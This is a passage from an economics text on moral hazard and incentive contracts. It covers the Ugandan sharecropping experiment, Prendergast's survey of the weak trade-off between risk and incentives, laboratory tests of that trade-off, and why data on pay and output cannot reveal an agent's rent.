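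Tenants with the larger share spent more than twice as much on fertiliser and grew more of the riskier crops, such as peanuts and tomatoes. Their output was also more than twice as sensitive to the weather. Burchardi and colleagues estimate that extra inputs and extra risk-taking each account for about half of the rise in output. So the tenants changed the shape of the distribution of output as well as its average, as a flexible agent can.

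The tenant's larger share cost the landlord about $10 per season, a fifth of the landlord's expected income. For plausible levels of risk aversion, the gain was worth as much to the tenant as a sure payment of $45 to $55. This estimate counts only income, not the burden of any extra work. Even so, a tenant with enough money could probably have compensated the landlord in advance, leaving both better off.

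BRAC learned from focus groups that most potential tenants would find a fixed rent unsuitable because they could not easily borrow and farming was risky. The first reason concerns limited liability and the second concerns risk aversion. The experiment shows how much tenants respond to a larger share of the crop, but not which reason does more to keep that share low.

The size of the response may differ for other farmers. Output rose by 69 per cent in the first season but only 27 per cent in the second, when BRAC told tenants about their new terms three months late. The tenants also had more schooling than most Ugandan tenant farmers, and Burchardi and colleagues' estimates suggest the effect might be about 40 per cent smaller for a farmer with average schooling. About a quarter of the control group dropped out of the crop survey in the first season, although the main results hold under pessimistic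 assumptions about the missing tenants.

### Do riskier jobs have weaker incentives?

If employers have to pay workers to bear risk, they should offer weaker incentives where output is noisier. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected studies of this relationship. Franchising counts as a strong incentive because a franchisee's income depends much more on the store's results than a salaried manager's does.

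| Occupation | Weaker incentives where risk is higher | No clear relationship | Stronger incentives where risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchisees | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Only three of the 19 studies found the predicted relationship, and all three were about executives.

Prendergast's explanation is that employers delegate more decisions when they are uncertain what a worker should do. He describes a construction company that pays its project manager in Canada mostly by salary but ties the pay of its manager in Armenia to profit. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it can give instructions and check that the manager follows them. In Armenia it has to rely on the manager's judgement, and paying for results discourages him from misusing that freedom.

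In a simple version of his model, only the agent knows which of two tasks is more valuable. He does the task he enjoys more if the principal pays for effort, and the more valuable one if she pays for output. When the values of the tasks are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ, the better task is worth on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, more than the mean. If measuring output costs 1 more than monitoring effort, paying for output is worthwhile only when σ exceeds about 1.8. Agents in this model are risk neutral, so uncertainty raises the value of incentives without adding a risk premium.

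Some of the evidence supports this explanation. In all eight studies Prendergast cites on the question, firms were more likely to franchise stores that were hard to monitor directly, for instance because they were far from headquarters. Lafontaine (1992) found that firms franchised more in riskier sectors, but that risk had no clear relationship with the royalty rate they charged franchisees. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Rao (1971) found that tobacco farmers were more likely than rice farmers to pay a fixed rent, although tobacco yields were less certain. Rao pointed out that land suited to rice was rarely suitable for anything else, which left rice farmers with fewer decisions to make.

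Prendergast's argument depends on a reliable measure of output. If uncertainty also makes results easier to manipulate, the relationship between uncertainty and incentive pay can reverse. A surgeon paid for patients' survival might turn away the riskiest cases, and colleagues would find this harder to detect in experimental surgery than in routine operations.

Poor measures of performance can also weaken incentives, even without a payment floor or risk premium. Georgiadis gives the example of Volkswagen, which promised executives and engineers large rewards for meeting sales targets in the United States. Cheating was easier than improving the cars, so employees disguised the emissions of the company's diesel engines. A principal who foresees such behaviour has good reason to offer a smaller bonus, so weak incentives in field data are not in themselves evidence of limited liability or risk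 aversion.

The puzzle may also arise because workers are not matched to jobs at random. If the farmers who mind risk least grow the riskiest crops, they may accept strong incentives for growing them, even though they too dislike risk. Prendergast reports that Ackerberg and Botticini (2002), after allowing for such matching, found that wealthier farmers were more likely to rent land for a fixed sum. This fits the idea that wealth makes people more willing to bear risk. But a wealthy farmer can also pay the rent after a bad harvest, so we would expect the same finding under limited liability.

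### Measuring the price of risk

In the laboratory, researchers can vary risk while holding the job and the workers fixed. Corgnet and Hernán-González (2019), in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, found that when output became a noisier measure of effort, principals raised fixed pay and cut the piece rate, but only by about 8 per cent. Agents nevertheless produced substantially more than without the noise, and principals earned more. In the standard model with constant absolute risk aversion, noise never benefits the principal. Corgnet and Hernán-González show that the results could be explained by loss aversion, which is disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain, or by risk aversion that varies with income.

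Other experiments give mixed results. Chowdhury and Karakostas (2020) found a 13 per cent cut in the piece rate where the standard theory predicted a cut of one third. Dohmen and colleagues (2021) found that agents did not ask for lower piece rates when output was risky.

Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test in *Against the Odds!*. They asked agents for the lowest fixed pay they would accept at different levels of performance pay. Agents chose their effort at a stated monetary cost, and no principal chose the contract, so neither fairness nor the principal's attitude to risk could affect the terms. They found a robust trade-off between risk and incentives, even among agents who were risk-seeking overall, which the standard theory rules out.

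Their explanation is that such agents give too much weight to a small chance of a lucky result. These agents enjoy some risk, but each increase appeals to them less, and eventually they want compensation for taking more. An agent can therefore prefer his present gamble to a sure payment equal to its average, yet demand extra pay for a riskier gamble. Flat pay would not be the cheapest option for such an agent even if the principal could observe his choice, so the usual formula for the first-best cost would not apply.

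In Hoppe and Schmitz's experiment, the principal bore all the risk when the contract could specify effort but pay could not depend on the outcome. A wage of 14 for high effort would have given both players an expected payoff of 10, but the most common wage was 12, which gave the principal an expected 12 and the agent 8. Hoppe and Schmitz interpret the difference as a risk premium for the principal. When pay could depend on the outcome, the most common contract for high effort shared the risk equally, giving each player 11 after success and 5 after failure.

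### Why pay and output do not reveal the rent

To measure a rent in the field, we would need to know the agent's disutility from the work. We could infer only part of this from data on pay and output, even if the agent is risk neutral and the project can only succeed or fail.

Suppose researchers observe the agent from the running example under two contracts, neither of which pays anything after failure. He succeeds 30 per cent of the time with a bonus of 3 and 60 per cent of the time with a bonus of 6, so his marginal cost is 3 at the lower success rate and 6 at the higher one. If his costs are convex and doing nothing is free, reaching 30 per cent could have cost him anything from 0 to 0.9, and going from there to 60 per cent could have cost another 0.9 to 1.8. His expected pay at the higher bonus is 3.6, so his surplus over doing nothing could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.7. The true surplus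 is 1.8, but researchers could not determine that from these data.

More bonuses, especially small ones, would narrow the range. The experiment in Uganda compared only two shares, 50 and 75 per cent, so it doesn't show how hard tenants would have worked for less than half the harvest. Researchers would also need to know the agent's outside option and, if he is risk averse, his utility function. Without these, none of the field studies measures how far a contract is from the first-best cost. The laboratory studies can measure this only because the experimenter sets the costs, and even there the participants' attitudes to risk remain unknown.

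A principal can still use such data to find a more profitable contract, even if she never learns how much rent the agent gets. Georgiadis and Powell, in *Optimal Incentives under Moral Hazard*, show that if she assumes how much the agent values extra money, she can use the data to predict the distribution of output under a contract she has never tried. They test this on an experiment by DellaVigna and Pope in which people did a real task under different payment schemes. They use the results from any two schemes to predict the results of the other five.
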